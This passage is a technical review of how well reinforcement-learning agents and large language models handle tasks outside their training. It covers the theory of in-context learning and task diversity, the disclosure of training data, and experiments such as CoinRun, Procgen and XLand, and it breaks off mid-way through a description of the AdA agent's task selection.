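# Reinforcement learning agents and large language models on tasks outside their training: what has been shown

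## What it means to do a task outside training

Generalisation is the ability of a trained machine-learning system to do well in situations that its training did not contain. Every useful learning system can do this to some extent, since a program that could only repeat its training examples would be a lookup table. Researchers disagree about whether a system that learned some games can play a different one, whether a system that learned to predict text can do work that nobody prepared it for, and what makes such attempts fail. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement-learning agents and large language models. Researchers test the two differently, and words like "zero-shot" and "general" have slightly different meanings in each field.

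### How the two kinds of system learn

A reinforcement-learning (RL) agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. At each step it receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy, which is now almost always a neural network. The sum of rewards over one attempt (an episode) is the return. Over a very large number of episodes, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high return become more likely. This requires someone to specify the reward, but not to show the agent the correct actions.

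For a long time, researchers tested reinforcement learning agents only in the exact environments where they had trained them. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual benchmarks, such as Atari games, work this way. The resulting agents did badly on slightly altered levels, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting position changed.

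Training a large language model begins with pretraining, the largest stage. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training is everything after that. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns reward for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model, was pretrained on large and diverse datasets and then underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant.

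Someone can then give the model a task without training it further. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this by rewriting the task as text for the model to continue. It is called zero-shot use when the text includes at most an instruction with the question, and few-shot use, or in-context learning, when a few worked examples come before the question. In few-shot use, the model learns the task from its input without any change to its weights.

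"Zero-shot" means something different in RL than in language research. Kirk and colleagues rule out any training in the test environments and any data from them, but they allow a policy with memory to adapt to what it encounters within a single episode. Under their definition, an agent that explores a new maze, finds the exit and then goes straight back to it in the same episode would still count as zero-shot, though a language researcher might call this in-context learning.

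### Four meanings of "not designed for"

In the weakest sense, a task is outside training if it was not the training objective. Translating French is outside a pretrained model's training in this sense, because pretraining optimises only next-token prediction. But the web contains many French sentences next to their English versions, and a model that learned to predict such pages has in effect practised translation many times. Showing that a task was not the training objective is therefore not, on its own, evidence of generalisation.

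A stronger claim is that the training data contained no example of the task. A board game invented last week qualifies if nothing much like it existed before. It is hard to decide what counts as an example, because no sharp rule separates one task from another. This morning's crossword, for instance, is a new puzzle but also an example of the familiar task of solving crosswords.

A task can be outside training even if all its parts were in training, because it combines them in a new way. Such a task calls for compositional generalisation, which Hupkes and colleagues define as the ability to recombine previously learned elements systematically. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that has mastered the basics of stacking blocks and must now stack them in an unfamiliar configuration.

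A task may also need something that training did not contain, such as a fact, a concept or a physical quantity outside the range the system has encountered. The system then has to extrapolate, or discover what is missing during the attempt, because rearranging what it has learned will not be enough.

Kirk and colleagues use a toy example to distinguish recombination from extrapolation. An agent trains in a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. In some training environments friction lies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1; in the others gravity lies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9 requires recombination, because the agent has seen both values in training but never together. A test with friction 0.2 requires extrapolation. Even recombination is hard here, because the agent had no chance to learn that friction and gravity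 can vary independently. Kirk and colleagues think extrapolation is unlikely to occur with standard RL methods, since there is no reason to expect a policy to treat an unseen value correctly. They would look for it in methods that add knowledge from related environments, built-in assumptions about how the world varies, or adaptation during testing.

### How far a test lies from training

Tests also differ in how much of the situation is new. A rough ordering, from near to far:

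| What is new | For an RL agent | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | A fresh level of a game it trained on | A fresh question of a familiar type |
| Tasks in a known world | A new goal among familiar objects and rules | A new kind of question about familiar kinds of text |
| Worlds | A game with other rules, objects or physics | An invented language or game with rules of its own |
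| Domains or kinds of data | A physical robot, after training in simulated games | Images or motor commands, after training on text |

Researchers often use Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, to test agents on new instances of a task. A program generates each level from a random seed. In the standard protocol, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of one game and then plays levels from the full range of seeds. The 200 training levels are a random sample from that range, so the test is still in-distribution even though nearly every level is new to the agent.

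On a new task, unlike a new level, the system has to find out what the task is. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. They write the distribution of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. If only $p(x)$ changes between training and test (a covariate shift), the inputs look different but each input keeps the same right answer, so a system that learned the task should still perform well. If $p(y \mid x)$ changes (a label shift), the same input has a different right answer, and no system could work that out from the input alone. The remedy is to specify the task in the input. A language model gets an instruction, and an agent whose reward differs from task to task usually needs some description of its goal.

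The steps between rows of the table are unequal, and distance from training depends on the breadth of training as much as on the test. An unfamiliar strength of gravity is a smaller change for an agent that trained under many strengths than for an agent that trained under only one. Kirk and colleagues offer a finer ranking by type of variation. Intermediate values on a numerical scale are probably easiest, followed by unseen combinations of familiar values, then values beyond the ends of the scale. New members of an unordered category, such as a type of object the agent has never met, are hardest. It is often impossible to place a language model's test in this ordering, because a model trained on much of the public web may have already encountered the supposedly new world.

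### The generalisation gap

For RL, Kirk and colleagues formally define a family of related environments in their survey. The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and probabilities for moving from one state to the next. They use a version that adds a context $c$, which stays fixed during an episode and determines everything that can differ between members of the family, including layout, physics, appearance and reward. All members share the same set of available actions. In Procgen the context is the level's seed, and in the simulator above it is the values of friction and gravity.

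The experimenter chooses one set of contexts for training, $C_{\text{train}}$, and another for testing, $C_{\text{test}}$. Write $R(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. The generalisation gap is then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_{\text{train}}}[R(\pi, c)] - \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_{\text{test}}}[R(\pi, c)],$$

the mean return on the training environments minus the mean return on the held-out ones.

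A small gap between training and held-out scores doesn't necessarily mean that an agent plays new levels well. If agent A averages 90 points on its training levels and 60 on held-out levels, while agent B averages 50 and 45, B has a much smaller gap (5 points against 30), but A is still better at new levels. Someone deploying one of them in an unfamiliar setting might still choose B, because its training score better predicts how it will do there. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero. The gap also means very little if the held-out levels are easier or give reward on a different scale. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend performance on the held-out environments as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

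They are also wary of families in which a seed is the only context. A seed fixes many features of a level at once, and the experimenter cannot easily tell which of them are new in a given test. Such a benchmark measures only overall generalisation. To test whether an agent can recombine or extrapolate, the experimenter needs contexts that can be set by hand, such as friction and gravity.

### What a clean test needs

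To show that a system did a task outside its training, an experimenter must know what the training data contained, have kept the task out of it, and have something to compare the system's score with.

An RL agent that starts from random weights meets the condition on training data almost automatically, because all its experience comes from the simulator. Language models seldom meet it. Hupkes and colleagues, who reviewed 449 papers, use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assumed a difference between training and test data without checking. One of their examples is BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Several of its tasks are meant to measure generalisation, but the training data of the tested models was not public. Researchers can partly address this problem by fine-tuning a model on one set of tasks and testing it on another. The pretraining data remains unknown, but the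 experimenter controls the fine-tuning data and can compare scores with and without it. Few studies made that comparison when Hupkes and colleagues wrote in 2022.

Keeping a task out of training also takes more than deleting a file, because test questions and near copies of them spread across the web and into training data. Researchers call this contamination and probe for it by altering familiar tasks.

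A test score needs a baseline to be interpreted. Suppose a language model gets 70% on a held-out test of legal reasoning. If the questions are yes-or-no, chance is 50% and the model has shown a modest ability; if each question has ten options, chance is 10% and the same score is far more impressive. Comparing the score with chance doesn't show where the ability came from. Suppose the study concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the model scored 68% on the legal test before that training. Then the training added two points, which may be noise, and the model already had nearly all the ability. If the earlier score was 30%, the 40-point gain would suggest transfer, though some of it might only come from the model learning to put its answers in a form the grader accepts. A third baseline is the score of a specialist model trained directly on legal questions. If the specialist gets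 72%, the general model has almost everything that direct training would have given it; if the specialist gets 97%, the general model is far behind.

A result can be well above chance and close to the specialist's score yet provide no evidence of transfer, and a reader who sees only one of the baselines cannot tell whether it does.

### A general method and a general agent

"General" can describe a learning method or the agent it produces. Researchers using Procgen usually look for one algorithm that does well on every game, but they train a separate policy for each game. Such an algorithm is a general method, as is DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that learns many different games and control tasks with the same settings. Learning one of those games does not make a network good at the others. A general agent is a single network, with one set of weights, that does many tasks. Hupkes and colleagues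 draw a similar distinction for language, between studies of a model instance (one fixed set of weights) and studies of the training procedure that produced it.

A general method still needs an environment, a reward and a new training run for each new task, so its success is evidence about what people could build. Only a test of a single agent is evidence about what an existing system can already do, and the test has to include tasks the agent did not train on. A network that plays fifty games because it trained on all fifty is a general agent in a sense, but its scores on those games don't measure how well it would play a new one.

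### What developers disclose

For the leading language models, the condition most often unmet is knowledge of the training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found training data among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports, not even IBM, which scored 95. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The drop may partly reflect new indicators and newly added companies, but most companies scored in both years also fell, including OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29.

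Since 2 August 2025, European law has required providers to publish a summary of their models' training content, though models already on the market have two more years to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. In late August, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had still not published one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

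OpenAI and Anthropic have since published summaries, but these are of little help in finding out whether a particular task was in training. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes other public datasets by broad category. For GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, OpenAI reports private third-party data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts" and lists no dataset by name. Anthropic (2026) writes in its summary for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers may meet "most forms of publicly available online data", and that it collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. A benchmark that was on the open web before collection ended could therefore be in the data, and outsiders cannot check. The official template is partly responsible, because it is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and it sorts data by source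 (public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data), not by the tasks a model practised.

For these models, then, we often have only the developer's word that a task was not trained for. For example, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification of which of its alignment evaluations its staff had constructed after training, according to the card's change log. A test that did not yet exist cannot have been in the training data word for word, but only OpenAI can say whether training contained something very similar.

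## What theory says should carry over

Web text contains many tasks besides translation, along with their solutions. For example, a page may have an exam question followed by the answer. To give the actual next words a high probability, a model has to answer the question, at least approximately. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-2, reported that a model trained only to predict the text of millions of web pages began to do such tasks without explicit supervision. On CoQA, a set of questions about documents, it scored 55 F1 (a measure of overlap with the reference answers), matching or beating three of four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 training examples.

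The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. If a task occurs in the training text, a model that fails at it predicts that text worse than a model that succeeds, so the best possible predictor must succeed. For a real model, which is only close to the best, it also matters how common the task is. Suppose a skill affects one token in a million and improves the prediction of each such token by 5 bits. The average gain is 0.000005 bits per token, so a model could lack the skill and still come that close to the minimum loss.

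### Prediction and compression

These bits can be taken literally. Information theory since Claude Shannon's work of 1948 has linked prediction to compression: if a predictor gives an event probability $p$, an efficient code can record the event in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and a token with probability 1/1024 costs 10. Apart from a small rounding cost, a whole text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ then takes

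$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

bits. The expected value of this sum is the cross-entropy loss that language models minimise in training. A model with a lower loss on some text can therefore compress that text into fewer bits without losing anything, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains.

Some researchers have treated compression as a test of intelligence, on the intuition that good compression requires finding the rule behind the data. For example, a multiplication procedure takes far less space than a table of a million products, and it gives products that are missing from the table. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea from text-compression tests of 1999 to the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress Wikipedia. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) extended it to language models that compress images and sound.

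But the equivalence guarantees nothing about the missing products. Code length measures how well a model predicts the text it is scored on. Two models can assign the same probabilities to all of that text and still differ completely on inputs that don't appear in it.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

One explanation of in-context learning is that the model learns many tasks during pretraining and uses the examples in the prompt to infer which task it faces.

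Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general mathematics. Each training sequence comes from a task $\theta$, which occurs with prior probability $P(\theta)$. The network has to predict the sequence without being told the task. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is then

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}),$$

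where $x_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$. This predictor averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the sequence so far. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because minimising the ordinary prediction loss already pushes it towards this solution.

Suppose 90% of training sequences came from task A and 10% from task B, and a prompt contains three examples that are each three times as likely under B as under A. Together, the examples are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely under B. This gives B a weight of 0.1 × 27 = 2.7 against 0.9 for A, so B's posterior probability is 2.7/3.6 = 0.75. Two more examples of the same strength would raise it to 0.96. A task C that never occurred in training has a prior of zero, so its posterior probability stays at zero however well it fits the examples.

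The same reasoning limits how much worse the averaged predictor does on a rare task. It gives any sequence at least $P(\theta^*)$ times the probability that the true task $\theta^*$ gives it, so its total code length exceeds that of a specialist in the true task by at most $-\log_2 P(\theta^*)$ bits. This bound is 3.3 bits for task B and about 20 bits for a task with a prior of one in a million, which is small when spread over a long prompt, but there is no bound for task C.

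Ortega and colleagues checked this by training a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses from coins with unknown biases. The network's memory states came to resemble the running counts of heads and tails that an exact Bayesian predictor would keep. The guarantee assumes that the true source of the data is among the training tasks, that the network can represent the best predictor, and that training finds it. For sequences longer than those in training, or memory states that training never produced, the predictions depend entirely on how the particular network generalises.

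Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, adapted the idea to text. In their model every document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, where a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept. A prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" looks unlike any biography, because it jumps from a nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the model's answer still converges on the best one if, for every rival concept $\theta$,

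$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}}^{\theta} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}^{\theta}.$$

The left side adds up how strongly each of the $k$ tokens in an example favours the true concept $\theta^*$ over the rival. The right side is the error caused by the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples provide more evidence per join, so they help even when the extra tokens are in the question rather than the answer.

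The proof assumes that a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of random process, generates each document, that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept was among the pretraining concepts. Real text is not a mixture of hidden Markov models, and no real model fits its data exactly. The third assumption is usually impossible to check because of the limits on disclosure described earlier.

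Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic dataset of about 10 million tokens with five concepts. Transformers trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. A transformer trained on only one concept did not improve with examples, and learning from the prompt also failed when the prompts used five concepts absent from pretraining.

The same experiments bear on the argument from compression, because even on data built to match the theory, the loss did not determine how well a model learned from its prompt. With the smallest vocabulary, a 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer reached the same validation loss, 1.33, and scored 81% and 85% on in-context tasks, a difference within the error margins. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but scored 96%.

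Later accounts relax some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one with an error bound of $\log(N)/\tau$ for $N$ component tasks and a prompt of length $\tau$. This has the same form as the bound of Ortega and colleagues if all $N$ tasks are equally common. It is less clear that actual language models behave this way. A Bayesian learner shown examples whose order carries no information must satisfy the martingale property, which means that if it samples further examples from its own predictions and updates on them, its forecast should not change on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate this property. The Bayesian account probably best describes the solution that training pushes models towards, and real models may remain far from it.

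### How many training tasks are enough

The Bayesian account implies that a model cannot solve a task to which its prior assigns zero probability. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that a trained network can solve such tasks if its training tasks are varied enough.

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression tasks, each defined by a hidden list of eight coefficients $\mathbf{w}$. The network receives up to 16 examples of inputs $\mathbf{x}$ with outputs $y = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ plus noise, and predicts each output from its input and the earlier examples. They pretrained on a fixed set of $M$ coefficient lists and tested on new lists from the same normal distribution. They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. One is the exact Bayesian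 predictor for the $M$ training tasks, which can only average those lists. The other is ridge regression, which is optimal when any list from the distribution may occur.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and from between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000) it was close to optimal on coefficient lists it had never seen. The exact threshold is the number of tasks above which training on more sequences per task made the transformer more like ridge regression rather than more like the memorising predictor. With only 1,024 training tasks, the transformer already did better than the memorising predictor on new tasks.

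Above the threshold, the network solves new tasks because it does not fully minimise its training loss. A predictor that memorised the training tasks would get a lower loss on them but do worse on new ones. This counts against the idea that better prediction of the training data always means broader ability. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network was just a memoriser with imprecise memory. They compared it with a predictor that smoothed the memorised tasks by the best possible amount, and the network still did better than the smoothed predictor.

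The threshold grew slowly as the problem became harder, from about $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 coefficients to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. A larger network may therefore need a greater variety of tasks before it stops memorising, though widening the larger transformer did not raise the threshold.

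It is hard to know how much of this applies to language. Every "new" task here is still linear regression, with coefficients drawn from the same distribution as in training, so the experiment does not test other kinds of problems. No one knows how to count the tasks in a text corpus, and the number 16,000 has no obvious counterpart there. Below the threshold, adding data without adding variety made performance on new tasks worse, and this qualitative finding seems more likely to carry over.

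### Why the best training policy can fail a test

In supervised learning, a model that does well on enough training examples usually does well on new ones from the same distribution. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) proved that in reinforcement learning, a policy chosen for doing well in the training environments can fail badly in new ones, even when they come from the same distribution.

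In one thought experiment, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so the best policy there is to rely on the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better, but peeking was never the best choice during training. With enough training zoos, the problem goes away because the robot learns to read maps in general.

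Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar test with pictures of clothing. An agent guesses what a picture shows, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard RL algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which is optimal once it has learned the training pictures. On an unfamiliar picture, it either guessed right the first time or repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely.

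Suppose that, based on the training evidence, a new picture has a 90% chance of showing a shirt and a 10% chance of showing a coat, and the episode stops after 20 guesses. An agent that always answers "shirt" loses 2 points on average, while one that tries "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.1. An agent without memory can't rule out answers it has already tried. Its best policy is to guess at random, choosing "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%, in proportion to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1. This loses about 0.6 points on average. All three approaches can score perfectly on training pictures with known labels, so the training reward doesn't favor the better ones.

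Many possible environments can be compatible with what an agent experienced in training, and the agent cannot tell which of them it is in. Even if the screen shows the complete state of a game, some information is hidden from the agent because it does not know how to interpret everything it sees. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent observes only part of the state). In this problem, each episode takes place in one of the compatible environments, drawn according to its probability, and the agent is not told which. They proved that a policy's expected test score equals its expected score in this problem. A policy that is optimal in one of the environments can have an expected score arbitrarily far below the best achievable, and the best policy may even take actions that are suboptimal in every one of them. Adding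 a fixed amount of randomness does not reliably help, because an agent should explore in an unfamiliar maze but act decisively in a familiar one.

The result assumes a correct prior over environments, which nobody has for a game played from pixels. It also describes only the worst case. Ghosh and colleagues built a practical approximation of the ideal from four policies, each trained on a different resampling of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreement. They tested this method, LEEP, on four Procgen games with the usual 200 training levels. It beat PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. They had chosen games known to have large generalisation gaps, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. On Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy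 it started from.

### What success at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have learned a world model. Here, a world model means an approximation of the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

A goal in their theorem is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent in the sense that, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then its choices alone determine an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each such probability, with

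$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)} \cdot p(1-p)}.$$

For an event with probability 0.3 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101.

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals to estimate transition probabilities. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of a robot's pushes and then closes again. With its first move, the robot commits to one of two goals for the next 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the first goal when $k$ is well above 30 and the second when $k$ is well below. An observer can estimate the probability by varying $k$ and noting where the choice switches, without looking inside the robot. The method requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next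 moment without its choices containing any information about the transition probabilities.

The theorem requires a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent observes the whole state and can get from any state to any other. An environment where a robot can permanently break a vase doesn't qualify, because the robot can't get back to a state where the vase is intact. The agent must also act deterministically, whereas language models usually sample their outputs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies and partly hidden states. For random policies, the extension requires $\delta$ below 1/2 and gives a less accurate estimate. The theorem also requires the agent to be competent at every goal, but this may be less limiting than it seems. In an artificial environment with 20 states,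 Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, and still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

This is a strong result about what a general agent must contain, but it does not identify a training method that produces one. Richens and colleagues note that the agent's policy contains the information but the agent need not use it to plan. An imperfect agent can also be badly wrong about rare events. The theorem concerns new goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues compare it with earlier work by Richens and Everitt on agents that adapt to changed environments, and conclude that such adaptation requires strictly more knowledge, including causal relations that the transition probabilities do not determine.

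Richens and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of simple multi-step goals could give an agent enough knowledge of its world to handle any task in principle. But an agent that has the knowledge for each step may still fail to complete the sequence. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used RL to train language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on single operations, such as inserting one item into a list. The models often got better at single operations but improved little or not at all on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on whole sequences for the same number of training steps improved performance on sequences and largely preserved or improved performance on single operations.

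He and colleagues attribute part of this to compounding errors. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, completes 30 steps correctly about 55% of the time. The other part is that a long sequence leads the model into intermediate states that single-step training may not have covered, where its accuracy may be below 98%.

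## Reinforcement-learning agents tested in worlds they never saw

It is hard to work out from theory how many environments an agent must train in before it can cope with a new one. Experimenters can measure this by training agents from scratch, because they then know exactly what the agents have practised.

### New levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game called CoinRun to test agents on levels they had not trained on. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward, without touching an obstacle. For each random seed, a program picks one of three difficulties, then chooses the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles to match. There are about four billion seeds, so an agent can train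 on a very large set of levels and still be tested on new ones.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. They trained every agent for 256 million steps, using either a small three-layer network or a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
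|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new levels. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network's score on new levels came within two points of its training score. The small network needed 16,000 to get that close, and its gap narrowed partly because its training score had fallen by ten points.

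When agents trained on 500 levels, several standard methods for reducing memorisation helped, including penalising large weights and placing random coloured patches over the image. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these. Cobbe and colleagues expected that benefit to vary a lot between games, which fits the theoretical result that a fixed amount of randomness does not reliably prevent memorisation.

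The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells near it, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones. The gap closed only when the number of training mazes reached somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) then introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they scored about as well on new levels as on training levels. In many of the games, agents also got better at the training levels as the training set grew, which is unusual in machine learning because a larger set is normally harder to fit. Agents probably learn skills on easy levels that help them on hard ones, so generalising better also improves their scores on the training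 levels.

Another Procgen experiment imitated the way researchers had usually trained agents on Atari games. Each agent played the same levels in the same order and went back to the first whenever it failed. Most agents became competent at the first several levels. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A rising training score in such a setup is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

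Larger networks generalised better in Procgen too. When agents trained on the same 500 levels, quadrupling the network's width, which multiplies its parameters by about 16, improved scores on new levels, though some games benefited much more than others. But *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant generalisation gaps in all 16 games for algorithms like PPO. These tests are the closest kind to training, because each agent plays new levels of the one game it trained on.

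### New games in a familiar world

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) wanted a single agent that could play games it had not practised. They built a simulated 3D environment called XLand. Each XLand task combines a world (the terrain, the objects and the players' starting positions), a game (a goal for each player) and the behaviour of up to two other players. The agent sees the world in first person and receives a description of its own goal. A match lasts two minutes, and the agent earns reward at every step where its goal is satisfied.

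The goals are written in a small formal language. Its basic statements describe whether one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another. A goal can offer several options, each requiring several statements to be true at once, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Hide and seek is one of the simplest games in this language, because the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's is not to be seen. With about 200 basic statements, and goals made of three options of three statements each, there are more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games.

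Stooke and colleagues found that RL on a fixed distribution of these tasks did not produce a capable agent, so they generated new training tasks based on the agents' performance. They also trained several generations of agents, each of which began by imitating the previous one. They measured progress by percentiles of the score across tasks, because an average can be high even when an agent fails completely at many games, if it scores very highly at others.

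The final agent earned some reward in every held-out evaluation task that a human could solve. This is a low standard, because an agent could meet it by satisfying its goal for one second out of 120. The agent also did well at capture the flag, although none of its 700,000 training games was capture the flag. Stooke and colleagues describe its behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal for any particular task. For example, it tried things out until it recognised that it had reached a rewarding state. It had to recognise this from the goal description, because the environment did not show it the reward.

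"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" describes hide and seek and capture the flag as far outside the training distribution. That may well be true of the games as a whole, but their controls, physics and types of object were the same as in training, and their goals were expressed in the same language. Handling new tasks in a familiar world is a real step beyond handling new levels, but a smaller one than the names of the games suggest.

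Training the agent for another 100 million steps on a new task, which took about 30 minutes of computing, could drastically improve its score. Agents that started from random weights often failed completely on the same task.

### Working out the rules during the test

Two years later, another DeepMind team made XLand less predictable by adding what they call production rules (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*). For example, a rule might make a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come near each other, and a purple cube appear. The rules differ from task to task, and the agent may see all, some or none of them. In one task, the agent must hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys the objects needed to make it if the agent tries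 the wrong pair.

Nobody can solve such a task reliably at the first attempt, so the agent gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The agent keeps its memory when the world resets after each trial, so if it destroyed the ingredients in the first trial, it can try another pair in the second with no change to its weights. Bauer and colleagues trained their agent, AdA, on episodes of one to six trials. Because the agent is trained on reward from the whole episode, using an early trial to explore can raise its total. This is the RL version of the argument by Ortega and colleagues that training on many tasks pushes a network with memory towards inferring which task it faces.

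Most randomly generated tasks are either too hard or too easy to learn much from, so the team compared two ways of choosing from a pool of billions. In the first, AdA and a policy that does nothing each play a candidate task ten times. The task enters training only if doing nothing does not succeed, AdA does not already do well, and AdA's scores vary enough. The second method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own future reward are worst. If $v_t$ is the reward the agent expects from step $t$ onwards, $r_t$ the reward it then gets and $\gamma$ a discount factor slightly below 1, the error is

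$$|r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - v_t|.$$

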